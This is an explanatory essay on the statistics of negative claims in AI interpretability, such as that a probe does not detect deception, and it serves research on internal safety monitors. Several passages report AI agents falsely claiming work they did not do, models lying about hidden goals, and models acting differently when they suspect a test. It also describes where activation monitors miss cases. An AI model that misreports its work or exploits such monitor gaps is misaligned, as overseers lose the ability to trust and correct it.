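# Establishing that an internal signal does not track a safety-relevant property

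## Internal signals, negative claims and the limits of a non-significant result

A large language model produces each word of its output through many layers of arithmetic, and the numbers that pass between those layers are the model's activations. Activations hold a good deal of information about what the model is computing, but they are long lists of numbers that are opaque to a human reader, as Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. An internal signal is any number that a researcher computes from activations in the hope that it rises and falls with a property of interest, such as whether an answer is deceptive or whether a user is asking for help with a crime. If it doesn't seem to, the researcher may make a negative claim, which is that the signal does not track the property. The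 usual evidence for such a claim is a non-significant result from a test on a few dozen examples, which is not enough to support it.

### Probes, features and how to score them

A probe is a small classifier trained on activations to predict a label. Zhang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *AgentDecept*, built one to catch AI agents that misreport their work. They gave agents everyday office and shopping tasks and put them under various kinds of pressure. A judge model then checked what each agent told the user against the record of what it had done. One agent, for example, reported deleting every eligible email thread when it had deleted none. The researchers ran the transcripts through an open-weight model, GLM-4.7-Flash, collected the activations at a single layer, and fitted a logistic regression to separate false claims from the rest. The probe scores every token (a word or piece of a word)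 that the agent wrote, and the highest score in a transcript is used as the score for the whole transcript.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a separate network that rewrites a model's activations as a few active components from a large dictionary, and each entry in that dictionary is called a feature. Researchers usually name a feature by looking at the text on which it is active. *White-Box Interpretability*, a digest of Anthropic's safety report for its model Claude Mythos Preview, describes a feature named "guilt and shame over moral wrongdoing" that became active on words such as "dishonest" while the model was proposing to empty some files instead of deleting them. Anthropic's pipeline flagged training transcripts in which features like this reached unusually high values. Shone and Dunlap (2026) note in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2* that both tools need preparation,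 since an SAE requires a dictionary and a probe requires labelled examples.

The most common score for a signal is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive example scores above a randomly chosen negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. Zhang and colleagues' probe reached 0.979 on 37 transcripts with false claims and 295 without, all from Google's Gemini models.

That result alone doesn't show that the probe is nearly ready to use as a monitor, because a monitor has to run at some threshold, and the people who follow up its alarms can only tolerate so many false ones. A metric that takes this into account is the detection rate at a fixed false-alarm rate, which is the share of positive examples the probe catches when the threshold is set to flag, say, 1% of the negative ones. At 1%, the same probe caught 18.9% of the transcripts with false claims (7 of 37).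 At 2% it caught 56.8%, and at 5% it caught all of them. These false-alarm rates are per turn, and the agents' transcripts averaged 16 turns, so the share of honest transcripts with at least one false alarm is probably a good deal higher. "This probe picks up false reports" and "this probe misses most false reports" are both fair descriptions of this experiment, depending on the metric, so readers can't easily assess a negative claim that leaves the metric out.

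### What people do with a negative claim

Laboratories now run monitors that read a model's internal activity. Anthropic has some in production (Lindsey, *Interpretability team priorities update*, 2026). OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (2026) lists activation probes as the first layer of the company's internal monitoring, ahead of a reviewing model and an investigating agent. Laboratories use these monitors partly because reading what a model writes may be getting less informative. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less monitorable than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) describes many monitoring techniques as new and their limits as poorly understood. Under these conditions,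 people will write up many negative results, and others will act on them.

A negative claim may lead people to drop a monitor. In *Caught in the Act*, Boxo, Yoo and colleagues (2025) trained linear probes to tell deceptive arguments from honest ones. The probes did no better than chance on models with 1.5 billion parameters, but reached 70–80% accuracy on models above 7 billion and passed 90% on versions of those models tuned for reasoning. The null result may well be correct for the small models, but a team that had tested only those and concluded that linear probes can't detect deception would have discarded a method that works on larger models.

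A negative claim can also count against a whole method. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, reported in 2025 that SAEs did worse than plain linear probes at detecting harmful intent in prompts unlike those in the training data, and the team made SAE research a lower priority. Marks, an interpretability researcher, doubted that the test had shown a limitation of SAEs in particular, and later posted an exchange with Neel Nanda, one of the team, under the report. In it, Nanda explained that the test was only one factor, alongside failures on other tasks and known defects of SAEs. Goodfire, an interpretability company, has argued that evaluations on clean, well-labelled data may underestimate what SAEs are good for. A decision of that size should rest on more than one null result, as this one apparently did.

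A negative claim is probably most dangerous when it is used for reassurance, because people are unlikely to recheck a signal they have filed as harmless. The clearest example is in Anthropic's safety report on Claude Sonnet 4.5, summarised in *Unread, Not Unreadable* (Henry, 2026). Anthropic put the model through 100 scenarios designed to lure it into a misaligned action. It never took one, but in more than 80 scenarios it wrote that it suspected a test. Researchers then steered it away from directions in its activations that seemed to represent this suspicion. With some of those directions, the model took misaligned actions in up to 8 or 9% of cases, though most settings stayed between 0 and 5%. Steering along random directions had no such effect. Anthropic interprets these results mildly. In its view, recognising a test mostly reminded the model of its principles, and even at its worst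 the steered model did no worse than its predecessor, which had a rate of about 11%. Still, anyone who had already declared the test-awareness signal irrelevant to behaviour would have taken the original rate of zero at face value.

### Twenty deceptive answers and twenty honest ones

Suppose a researcher trains a probe for deception and tests it on 20 deceptive and 20 honest held-out answers. The AUROC is 0.55, which means that the deceptive answer scored higher in 220 of the 400 possible pairs of one deceptive and one honest answer. Random scores would give about 200. The researcher writes that the probe does not track deception.

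How far could luck alone have moved that number? The standard error is the typical distance between an estimate and the true value when one repeats a study on fresh samples. For a signal that is pure noise, the standard error of AUROC is

SE = √[(n₁ + n₂ + 1) / (12 n₁ n₂)]

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of positive and negative examples. The formula comes from the Mann–Whitney test, whose statistic is simply the count of winning pairs. Divide that count by n₁n₂ and the result is AUROC. Here the standard error is √(41/4800), about 0.092, and it stays close to that for any true AUROC not far from 0.5.

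*Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (Patra and Jha, 2026) defines a 95% confidence interval as the result of a procedure that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies, provided that the researchers fixed their plan in advance. In this example, the interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of the estimate, from about 0.37 to about 0.73. That range includes an AUROC of 0.5, which would make the probe useless, 0.70, which would make it fairly good, and values below 0.5, which would mean it points the wrong way. Detection rates have the same problem. The 95% interval for the 7 transcripts out of 37 in *AgentDecept* is roughly 9% to 34%.

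The p-value is the probability of data at least as extreme as those observed if there were no effect and every other assumption of the analysis held. An AUROC of 0.55 lies 0.54 standard errors from 0.5, which gives a p-value of about 0.59. A signal that was pure noise would therefore give an AUROC at least this far from 0.5 in about 59% of such experiments. By convention, a result counts as significant when p is below 0.05, and this p-value is far above that threshold.

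A p-value does not show whether the study had a realistic chance of detecting an effect. That chance is the study's power, the probability that a planned test reaches its intended conclusion if a stated effect is the true one. With 20 examples in each class, the observed AUROC is significant only if it is above 0.68 or below 0.32. A probe whose true AUROC is 0.65 would reach significance only about 37% of the time, so a non-significant result is very weak evidence against such a probe. For 80% power, the usual target, the true AUROC must be 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors above 0.5, or about 0.76. This value is the study's minimum detectable effect, and it is slightly too high because the standard error shrinks a little as AUROC rises.

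Suppose the researcher now has 200 answers of each kind and the AUROC is again 0.55. The standard error drops to 0.029, and the interval runs from 0.49 to 0.61. The p-value is about 0.08, so the result is still non-significant, and a paper might report it in exactly the same sentence as before. But the phrase "not significant" would hide the fact that these data rule out the fairly good probe, while the 40 answers did not.

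### Reading "not significant" as "no effect"

In *Beyond “non-significant” results* (*PNAS*), Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner (2026) say that taking a non-significant result as evidence of no difference is among the most widespread and problematic misreadings in the scientific literature. They write that such a result can arise because there is no meaningful difference, or because the sample was too small or the data too noisy to detect one reliably. To distinguish these cases, they recommend equivalence testing, which checks whether the data rule out effects large enough to matter.

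The error lies more in the logic than in the sample size. A significance test assumes zero effect and checks whether the data are inconsistent with that assumption. If they aren't, zero effect remains plausible, but so do nearby effect sizes. The small study's observed AUROC of 0.55 is as far from 0.60 as from 0.50, so a researcher who had tested the assumption that the true AUROC is 0.60 would have got practically the same p-value and, by the same reasoning, could have concluded that the probe works.

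Lakens, in the textbook chapter *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses*, has an example from psychology that makes the point from another side. Researchers tire one group of people by having them carry heavy boxes, and want to be sure that this hasn't also changed their mood. With 15 people per group, average positive mood is 4.55 among the tired and 4.87 among the rest, p = .42, and the researchers write that mood did not differ. Then Lakens keeps every average and every standard deviation as it was and raises the groups to 200 people each. The p-value falls to 0.003. The gap of 0.32 was in the data both times. (No sample, however large, can show that an effect is exactly zero, which is why a workable negative claim has to be about effects too small to matter.)

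Published researchers often make this mistake. Murphy, Merz and colleagues (2025), in *Nonsignificance misinterpreted as an effect's absence in psychology*, read the discussion sections of 599 articles from ten psychology journals, published in 2009, 2015 and 2021. They estimate that 76–85% of articles that discussed a non-significant finding treated it as showing no effect. Only 4–8% explicitly raised the possibility that the effect exists and the study had missed it. The first figure is higher because they counted softer wording such as "the groups were similar" as an error and, where an article had several relevant statements, picked the most revealing one. Earlier counts, by other methods, ran from 38% to 72%, and the University of Oxford's announcement of the *PNAS* paper mentions about half of papers and conference talks. None of these figures covers AI research, where the mistake could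 be rarer or more common.

Murphy and colleagues found that none of the articles in their sample specified a smallest effect of interest. Authors may write "no effect" as shorthand for "no effect big enough to care about", and everyone may understand this, but that defence would be reasonable only if the authors had stated how big that is.

The failure to show that a probe works leaves the researcher with 40 answers and no conclusion. To claim soundly that the probe does not track deception, the researcher would have needed:

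1. A claim specific enough to be wrong, which names the signal, the model, the kind of deception and the metric.
2. A smallest effect size of interest, chosen before looking at the data. If a probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would still be worth running alongside other monitors, the study has to exclude 0.60.
3. An equivalence test, whose null hypothesis is an effect at least that large.
4. Independent examples. Twenty answers from four conversations carry less information than twenty answers from twenty.
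5. Enough of those examples to give the test a real chance of success, and more than one training run of the probe, since a single run may just have gone badly.
6. A positive control, meaning a case where the signal is certainly present and the same code, layer and probe do find it.
7. Trustworthy labels. If some of the "honest" answers were in fact deceptive, even an excellent probe will look mediocre.

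## What "does not track" can mean

A researcher who writes that a probe does not track deception could mean any of five things. Each needs its own evidence, and one of them is almost impossible to establish.

| Claim | Quantity to estimate | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| This score is not associated with the label on examples like these | The score's AUROC, or another stated metric, in the population behind the examples | An interval that lies wholly inside a margin around 0.5 |
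| No readout of a given family predicts the label | The performance of the family's best member | An upper limit on that performance, below any useful level |
| The activations carry no information about the label | The mutual information between activations and label | An upper limit that covers every possible readout |
| The signal adds nothing to an existing monitor or to the visible text | The gain when the monitor receives the signal as well | An interval that excludes any gain worth having |
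| The model does not use the signal | The change in behaviour after someone removes the signal | Almost no change, from a removal that demonstrably worked |

The claim about a single score is the easiest to test. The score needs no further training, so the main uncertainty comes from the sample. A claim about every feature in an SAE's dictionary covers thousands of scores and needs more data. Even for a single score, the result can depend on the metric. If deceptive answers get either very high or very low scores and honest answers get middling ones, AUROC can be 0.5 even though flagging both extremes would catch every deceptive answer.

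### Every readout of a family

When a linear probe for deception fails, the people who trained it usually conclude that deception is not linearly readable at that layer. That is a claim about all linear probes, including those the training run did not find.

Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, defined the quantity at stake, which they call V-information. V is a family of predictors, X the activations and Y the label:

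H_V(Y|X) = the lowest average of −log f[x](y) that any f in V can reach

I_V(X→Y) = H_V(Y|∅) − H_V(Y|X)

Here f[x](y) is the probability that predictor f gives to the correct label y after seeing x, and ∅ means that the predictor sees no activations. V-information is therefore how much the best predictor in the family improves on guessing from base rates. Xu and colleagues illustrate the need for it with encrypted messages. A reader with unlimited computing power could work out the enemy's plans in full from an intercepted message, but one who can't break the code learns almost nothing from it.

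A trained probe's result on held-out data gives a lower bound for the family, because the best member does at least as well, sampling error aside. A negative claim needs an upper bound, and Xu and colleagues proved that one is available: the V-information computed from a sample differs from the true value by at most a term for the family's flexibility plus a term that shrinks with the square root of the sample size. In their linear-regression case, with inputs, labels and weights all scaled to length 1 or less, guaranteeing an estimate within 0.1 nats with 95% probability takes about 120,000 examples. (A balanced yes-or-no label holds 0.69 nats.) That is a worst-case figure and real studies may need far fewer, but 40 answers are too few. With several thousand activations per token, some linear probe will fit almost any labelling of 40 answers perfectly, so the sample gives no upper bound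 for the family.

One family of probes can also fail where another succeeds. Cooney and colleagues had found probes ineffective in a setting where models conceal a hidden goal. In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) returned to that setting and trained larger probes, which read many layers and tokens, on about 153,000 transcripts. These probes distinguished a model's true hidden goal from other goals with an AUROC of up to 0.997. The earlier negative result may well be right for the probes that Cooney and colleagues trained. Since the probes and the training data both changed, it isn't obvious which change led to the better result.

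The most powerful family is not always the best choice, because a powerful probe might learn the task by itself. Hewitt and Liang (2019) raised this concern in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*. They trained probes to predict parts of speech from a language model's activations, and trained the same kinds of probe on a control task that assigned each word a random part of speech. A probe could solve the control task only by memorising the words. A linear probe scored 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control, a difference, or "selectivity", of 26.0 points. A small neural network scored 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of only 4.5 points, so its high accuracy was much weaker evidence of how the model organised the information.

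Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, objected that memorising words is a legitimate part of knowing a language, and that researchers should use the best probe they can get. They proposed instead comparing the activations with a version of them that has some information removed. Zhu and Rudzicz (2020), in *An information theoretic view on selecting linguistic probes*, argued that the two kinds of control are equivalent as long as both are randomised. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) described a probe whose selectivity contradicted other evidence about it, and questioned the assumption that activations can't encode a random task.

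Other papers apply the same idea with different controls. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) randomises labels by token position, because position alone partly predicted the outcome there. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) compares probes on a trained model with probes on copies that have random weights, to separate what the model computed from what the input already held. These controls guard against false positives, but they help less with a negative claim. Low selectivity means that one cannot tell what the probe exploited, as *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) puts it in reviewing the field, so it doesn't establish that the property is absent.

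### A linear probe at chance and a perfect non-linear one

Suppose a quiz-master asks a model for either a true statement or a false one, and the model gives one or the other. The activations' coordinate along one direction, x₁, is +1 if the request was for a true statement and −1 if it was for a false one. Their coordinate along another direction, x₂, is +1 if the model's statement is true and −1 if it is false. All four combinations are equally common. The label is disobedience, which occurs when x₁ and x₂ differ, so it is the exclusive-or of the two facts.

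A linear probe computes w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ for some weights w₁ and w₂ (a constant would not change the ranking). The disobedient answers score w₁ − w₂ and −(w₁ − w₂), and the obedient ones score w₁ + w₂ and −(w₁ + w₂). Each pair is symmetric around zero, so the pair further from zero has one score above both scores of the other pair and one below both. A disobedient answer therefore scores higher than an obedient one in two of the four comparisons, which gives an AUROC of exactly 0.5 whatever the weights. (If the pairs coincide, ties count as half and the AUROC is still 0.5.) A non-linear probe that computes −x₁x₂ gives +1 to every disobedient answer and −1 to every obedient one, for an AUROC of 1.

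Even with 200,000 answers, the linear probe's AUROC would be very close to 0.5, and an equivalence test would correctly support the claim that no linear probe ranks disobedient answers above obedient ones. But the claim that the activations carry no information about disobedience would still be false.

*LEACE* (2023) proves the general result that if the average activation is the same in both classes, no linear predictor can beat a constant guess under a convex loss, such as the one logistic regression minimises. The proof replaces every example with the average of its class, which cannot raise the expected loss. If the two averages are equal, all the examples are then identical, so the predictor can do no better than a constant guess. In the quiz both averages are zero, so the V-information for linear predictors is zero, although the total information is one bit.

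Even here, whether a score is "at chance" depends on the metric. The linear score x₁ − x₂ is +2 for one kind of disobedience, −2 for the other and 0 for obedience. A threshold of 1 catches half of the disobedient answers with no false alarms, and classifies 75% of all answers correctly. Someone who looked only at AUROC would reject this monitor. *Erasing the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that equal averages don't guarantee an AUROC of 0.5 in other datasets.

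Something similar happened with a model trained on move sequences from the board game Othello. *Emergent World Representations* (2022) reported that linear probes did poorly at recovering the board from the model's activations and that two-layer probes did much better. *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (2023) then showed that linear probes could read the board when the tile labels were "mine" and "yours" rather than "black" and "white". With those labels, *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) reports linear probe accuracies between 90.8% and 99.5%, depending on the layer. The colour of a disc is the exclusive-or of whose disc it is and whose turn it is, so the choice of label had made a linear property look non-linear. According to *Compressed Computation* (2025), Marks has observed that real models commonly have a separate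 direction for the exclusive-or of two features, so linear probes can do better on them than on the quiz.

### Why "no information" is out of reach

Pimentel and colleagues treated probing as an attempt to estimate mutual information, the total reduction in uncertainty about a label T that a representation R could give to an observer with unlimited computing power. For any probe q,

I(T;R) ≥ H(T) − H_q(T|R)

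where H(T) is the uncertainty about the label beforehand and H_q(T|R) is the probe's average log loss. A probe that does no better than guessing makes the right-hand side zero. All that follows is that the mutual information is at least zero, which is true of any two things whatever.

They then showed that the answer is known in advance. Processing a text cannot add information about a label, so the activations hold at most as much as the text S. But if different texts always produce different activations, someone could in principle convert the activations back into the text, and that conversion can't add information either. The two amounts must be equal:

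I(T;S) ≥ I(T;R) ≥ I(T;S)

The argument assumes that no two texts share the same activations. Pimentel and colleagues considered this a mild assumption, and Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible*, have since proved a version of it for decoder-only transformers, the type behind most chat models. They showed that, with probability one over the random starting weights, different prompts give different final activations at the last token, and that training by gradient descent preserves this. They also found no collisions in billions of comparisons on six models. The proof does not cover quantised models, which round their numbers coarsely.

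If anyone could work out from a transcript, however laboriously, that an answer is deceptive, the activations at the end of the transcript also contain that information. There are two exceptions where activations can contain no information about a label. The label may be unrelated to the text, such as the result of a coin tossed afterwards, or the activations may come from too early in the text. Activations at the fifth token, for example, can't reflect a later message beyond what the first five tokens predict. Neither exception is much use for a claim about deception.

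The same argument makes the positive claim nearly uninformative. Pimentel and colleagues concluded that researchers should study how easily information can be extracted. Hewitt, Ethayarajh and colleagues (2021), in *Conditional probing*, concluded that mutual information had been the wrong target, because a table that assigns each sentence its own integer has as much mutual information with the property as a language model's representation does. V-information avoids the problem by specifying the family of predictors, but it supports only a narrower claim.

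*What Lies Beyond Perception* (Mahran, 2026) derives a related limit without using probabilities. Let φ(s) be the model's internal state on input s, and p(φ(s)) the probe's reading of it. If two inputs give different readings, their internal states must differ, because p gives only one reading for each state. If the readings are equal, the states may still differ. In the quiz, the score x₁ − x₂ is 0 for both true and false statements made on request, though the model represents the two differently. A probe can therefore show that two states differ, but it can show that they are the same only if it gives every possible state of the model a different reading, and then only for the layer and position it reads.

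Mahran assumes that an observer either can or cannot tell two inputs apart, and that a model's reply depends only on its input, with any random seed counted as part of that input. Mahran leaves open how far the theory extends to graded and noisy discrimination. This matters for probes because their raw scores have many decimal places. Two different states will almost never get exactly the same score, so even a useless probe may count as separating nearly every pair of inputs. The result has more force for verdicts, where thousands of states share the reading "not flagged". It does not rule out bounded claims about readings over a population. For example, enough readings can support the claim that "no linear probe at this layer has an AUROC above 0.60".

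### What a signal adds, and whether the model uses it

A laboratory that already runs a text monitor may not care whether a probe works alone. Hewitt and colleagues measure what it would add by training one predictor on the baseline B together with the activations φ(X), and another on the baseline alone:

gain = Perf([B; φ(X)]) − Perf([B; 0])

Subtracting the baseline's score from the probe's can mislead, because the two may catch different cases. If a text monitor catches 90 lies out of 100 and a probe catches only the other 10, the probe looks far worse, yet together they catch all 100, though with both sets of false alarms. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) describes the "black-to-white boost", which is how much a monitor improves when it also receives the probe's scores. Hollinsworth and colleagues report an AUROC of 0.987 for their probes on one set of agent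 tasks, against 0.977 for the best monitor that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning. That gap of 0.01 is between two separate detectors, so it doesn't measure how much a laboratory would gain from running both.

How much internal access helps depends heavily on the examples, and it helps less where the transcript already settles the matter. Hollinsworth and colleagues studied two models that gave the same denial of having a hidden goal, though one was lying and the other was telling the truth. No monitor that reads only the text can tell these denials apart, but their probe did so with an AUROC of 0.995. A probe could therefore add nothing on an office assistant's transcripts and still add a great deal on examples like these.

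The usual causal test of whether a model uses a signal is to delete the probe's direction from the activations and see whether performance falls. Jiang (2026), in *Refit the Probe*, found that this deletion does not remove the information. In small models trained on tasks such as tracking whether a string holds an odd or even number of ones, a fresh probe on the altered activations recovered the original accuracy (0.988 against 0.987 in one case), because the model had stored the same quantity along other directions. Jiang then removed directions one after another until linear probes failed or a limit was reached. On two of the tasks, deleting a single direction had reduced performance by at most 4.9%. The fuller removal reduced it by 78 to 98% in nine of ten combinations of task and model, while random deletions of the same size reduced it by under 4%.

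Good evidence that a model does not use a property would therefore be that, after the property is removed, newly trained probes perform at chance and the model's behaviour is unchanged. Jiang found this in one training run of one model, and even there a non-linear trace could have survived. Failing to steer a model along a direction is no substitute for this test, since the model may use the property in another form. It is just as easy to make the reverse mistake and assume that information guided a model's answer because a probe can read it. In *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a probe recovered the right answer on 73.9% of the trials where the model had answered wrongly.

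### Where a claim holds

All five claims are about particular prompts, and the wording can matter more than the model. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied a common score for whether models recognise tests, which contrasts activations on prompts that announce an evaluation with activations on prompts that resemble ordinary use. Changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompts moved the correlation between the score and model size from +0.94 to −0.82 across the same four models. Which model was tested accounted for only 0.8% of the variance in the score. On a reliability scale that runs to 1, unlimited test items would raise the score's reliability from 0.018 to 0.021, whereas unlimited wordings would raise it to 0.541. A null result under one wording is therefore mostly evidence about that wording, even if it comes from thousands of examples.

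Claims about readouts and claims about use both depend on the layer tested, and the best layer can differ between them. In one language model that Jiang fine-tuned to track nested brackets, the probe was most accurate at layer 11, but deleting the probe's direction did the most damage at layer 7, so testing for use only at layer 11 would have missed the largest effect. Token position also matters. A probe on the last token of an answer can miss a signal that was easy to read while the model was writing the false sentence, and averaging over all the tokens can dilute it. Unstated choices of this kind, such as which layers to search and which tokens to drop before averaging, accounted for 27.5% of the variance in one of Noël's analyses, more than any other factor.

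A claim that a signal does not track a property is limited to the models tested. Boxo and colleagues' probes, for example, failed on small models but worked on larger ones. A claim about what the signal adds to a monitor also depends on the monitor in use at the time, and can become false if developers stop showing that monitor the model's written reasoning.

With its limits stated, the claim "the probe does not track deception" might become "In this model, on factual questions under ten wordings of the instructions, no linear probe on layer 20 at the last token of the answer has an AUROC above 0.60." The researcher's 40 answers can't support this claim, but a larger study could, provided there is a reason for choosing 0.60.

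## Choosing the smallest effect that would matter

A limit of 0.60 on a probe's AUROC has to be justified by what somebody would do with a probe that good. The smallest effect size of interest is the weakest association that would still change a decision, and the margin is that effect written on the scale of the metric. *Equivalence Testing and Interval Hypotheses* traces the idea to Hodges and Lehmann, two statisticians who in 1954 proposed testing against "the smallest difference of practical interest". If the margin is too wide, even a weak study will support the negative claim, but if it is too narrow, the study may need more examples than anyone can collect.

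People who run a monitor act on flagged transcripts, so it helps to begin with how many catches a given AUROC implies.

### From AUROC to catches

Suppose that a probe's scores on honest answers follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution, and that its scores on deceptive answers follow the same distribution moved up by d standard deviations. Draw one answer of each kind. The difference between their scores has mean d and standard deviation √2, because the two variances add, so the deceptive answer scores higher with probability

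AUROC = Φ(d/√2)

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z. A threshold that flags 1% of honest answers lies 2.33 standard deviations above their mean, and therefore 2.33 − d above the mean of the deceptive ones, so

detection rate at 1% false alarms = Φ(d − 2.33)

| d | AUROC | Detection rate at 1% false alarms |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 1% |
| 0.2 | 0.56 | 1.7% |
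| 0.36 | 0.60 | 2.4% |
| 0.5 | 0.64 | 3.4% |
| 1 | 0.76 | 9% |
| 2 | 0.92 | 37% |
| 3 | 0.98 | 75% |

A probe with an AUROC of 0.60 would therefore catch about 2.4% of deceptive answers, compared with 1% for flagging at random. Many laboratories could do without such a probe. But the table holds only for normally distributed scores with equal spread, so the share caught in practice may be higher or lower.

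A signal might score 10% of deceptive answers higher than any honest answer and do no better than chance on the other 90%. An SAE feature that is active on only one kind of lie could behave this way. A deceptive answer from the 10% outscores every honest answer, and one from the 90% outscores half of them on average, so the AUROC is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.55. At a 1% false-alarm rate, the signal catches all of the 10% and 1% of the rest, or 10.9% of deceptive answers. A signal with normally distributed scores would need an AUROC of 0.78 to catch as many. If the 10% were instead 9%, the AUROC would be 0.545, and a study with enough examples and a margin of 0.05 either side of 0.5 would correctly support the claim that the AUROC is negligibly different from chance. The researchers might then discard a signal that, at a 1% false-alarm rate, catches about ten times as many lies as random flagging.

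A signal can also have a high AUROC but catch no deceptive answers at a low false-alarm rate. If 2% of honest answers score above every deceptive one and the rest score below every deceptive one, the AUROC is 0.98. But a threshold that flags only 1% of honest answers falls within that top 2%, above every deceptive answer.

The probe that Zhang and colleagues trained to find false reports by AI agents is a milder case of this. With normal scores and equal spread, its AUROC of 0.979 would correspond to a d of about 2.9 and a detection rate of 71% at 1% false alarms. It caught 18.9%, although the comparison is rough because the researchers counted false alarms per turn. They also tried adding probes for concealment and evasive wording, with an alarm if any of the three crossed its threshold. This combined detector had a lower AUROC, 0.943, but at 1% false alarms it caught 7 transcripts, the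 same number as the single probe. The gap in AUROC would therefore have made almost no difference to a laboratory that can tolerate only 1% false alarms. At 5%, the single probe caught all 37 of its positive transcripts, while the combined detector caught 74% of its 39.

### A margin worked out from a reviewing budget

The best source for a margin is the decision that the signal would inform, with the costs of misses and false alarms written down. Suppose a laboratory's agents produce 100,000 transcripts a month, of which about 200 contain a deceptive report. A reviewer needs 15 minutes to read a flagged transcript, and keeping the probe running takes another 50 hours of staff time a month. The laboratory would spend up to 25 hours of reviewing to find one deceptive transcript, and this figure stands for the cost of a miss. (All these numbers are invented.)

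The probe runs at 1% false alarms and catches a share t of the deceptive transcripts. Its monthly cost, leaving aside the time spent on true catches, is

0.01 × 99,800 × 0.25 + 50 = 299.5 hours

Each catch is worth 25 hours, less the quarter of an hour that it takes to read, so the monthly benefit is

200 × t × 24.75 = 4,950t hours

The two are equal at t = 0.0605. To be worth using, the probe has to catch about 12 of the 200 deceptive transcripts, while random flagging would catch 2. The smallest effect of interest is therefore a 6% detection rate at a 1% false alarm rate, and the corresponding negative claim is that the probe's detection rate is below 6% at that false alarm rate.

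What is this margin in AUROC? With normal scores, a detection rate of 6% means a d of 0.78 and an AUROC of 0.71. Without that assumption the answer changes a great deal. Plot the detection rate against the false-alarm rate for every possible threshold, and AUROC is the area under the curve. If the odds of deception never fall as the score rises, the curve never bends upwards, so it can't pass below the two straight lines that join (0, 0) to (0.01, t) and (0.01, t) to (1, 1). The area under those lines is

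(1 + t − 0.01)/2

which for t = 0.06 is 0.525. A probe with an AUROC of only 0.525 could therefore be worth running. If the odds of deception do sometimes fall as the score rises, even 0.5 excludes nothing useful, as in the quiz example where one threshold caught half the disobedient answers at an AUROC of exactly 0.5. A researcher who intends to advise on a monitor should set the margin on the detection rate. Otherwise the researcher has to show that the scores are close to normal, or else use the much narrower AUROC margin.

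The 6% also depends on guesses. If a catch is worth 100 hours, the margin drops to 1.5%. If only 50 transcripts a month are deceptive, it rises to 24%, and if 1,000 are, it falls to 1.2%. Nobody knows how many deceptive transcripts the laboratory has, since the monitor is there to find them. Someone who wants to claim that the probe isn't worth running should probably use the lowest plausible margin, because the claim has to hold even under assumptions that favour the probe. A margin of 1.2% is barely above random flagging, so any feasible study is unlikely to support the claim, and the report should then say that the answer depends on how common deception is.

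The catches must also be ones that the laboratory would otherwise miss. In *Architecture Determines Observability of Transformers*, Carmichael (2026) measured these extra catches by training linear probes to find tokens that a model predicts badly, and comparing them with a monitor that flags tokens where the model's output shows low confidence. Any token with a loss above the median counted as an error. When each monitor flagged 20% of tokens in GPT-2, the errors that the probe caught and the confidence monitor missed made up 14.9% of all errors. Flagging tokens at random instead of using the probe would have given 13.0%, because the confidence monitor missed about 65% of errors and random flagging would catch a fifth of those. The probe therefore added 1.9 percentage points over random flagging, or 2.7 points when each monitor flagged 10%. On question-answering tasks, Carmichael reported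 extra catches of 10.9–13.4% in seven of nine combinations of model and task, but did not calculate what random flagging would catch there. A margin for extra catches should start from that random figure, since even a useless second monitor produces some.

### Margins borrowed from elsewhere

Researchers often have no budget or deployment in view, and take a margin from somewhere else.

Researchers may use an accepted benchmark, as economists who re-test null claims have done. Guo, Wu and Yiu (2026), in *The Deterministic Horizon*, asked why reasoning models fail at long puzzles that require exact tracking of a changing state. If the cause were only a bad preference about how long to reason, fine-tuning the models on solutions of the best length should help. They set the threshold for helping at a gain of 5 percentage points, because another intervention in the study had raised accuracy by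 an average of 5.7 points across twelve models. Fine-tuning raised it by 0.9 points. Basing the threshold on an improvement the models could make is better than picking a round number. However, the other intervention's gains ranged from 3.6 to 6.9 points, so at least one model fell short of the threshold even with that intervention. Guo and colleagues also acknowledge that the 5-point threshold is their own reading of the preference explanation, whose supporters had not given a figure.

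If a probe would replace another safety monitor, such as random audits or a model that reads transcripts, that monitor is a defensible benchmark for the probe, but not if the laboratory could run both.

When the negative claim answers an earlier positive one, the earlier study can supply the margin. The psychologist Uri Simonsohn proposed in 2015 that a replication should try to exclude the effect that the original study had a 33% chance of detecting. He called this approach "small telescopes" because the original study was too small to reliably detect anything weaker than that. For a study with 20 deceptive and 20 honest answers, 33% power requires a true AUROC of 0.64, about 1.52 standard errors above 0.5. With 200 of each, it requires 0.54. The rule is a fair way to judge whether the original study was evidence for anything, but it is hard to defend as a margin for a monitor, because a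 smaller original study gives a larger margin and so makes it easier to declare the signal useless.

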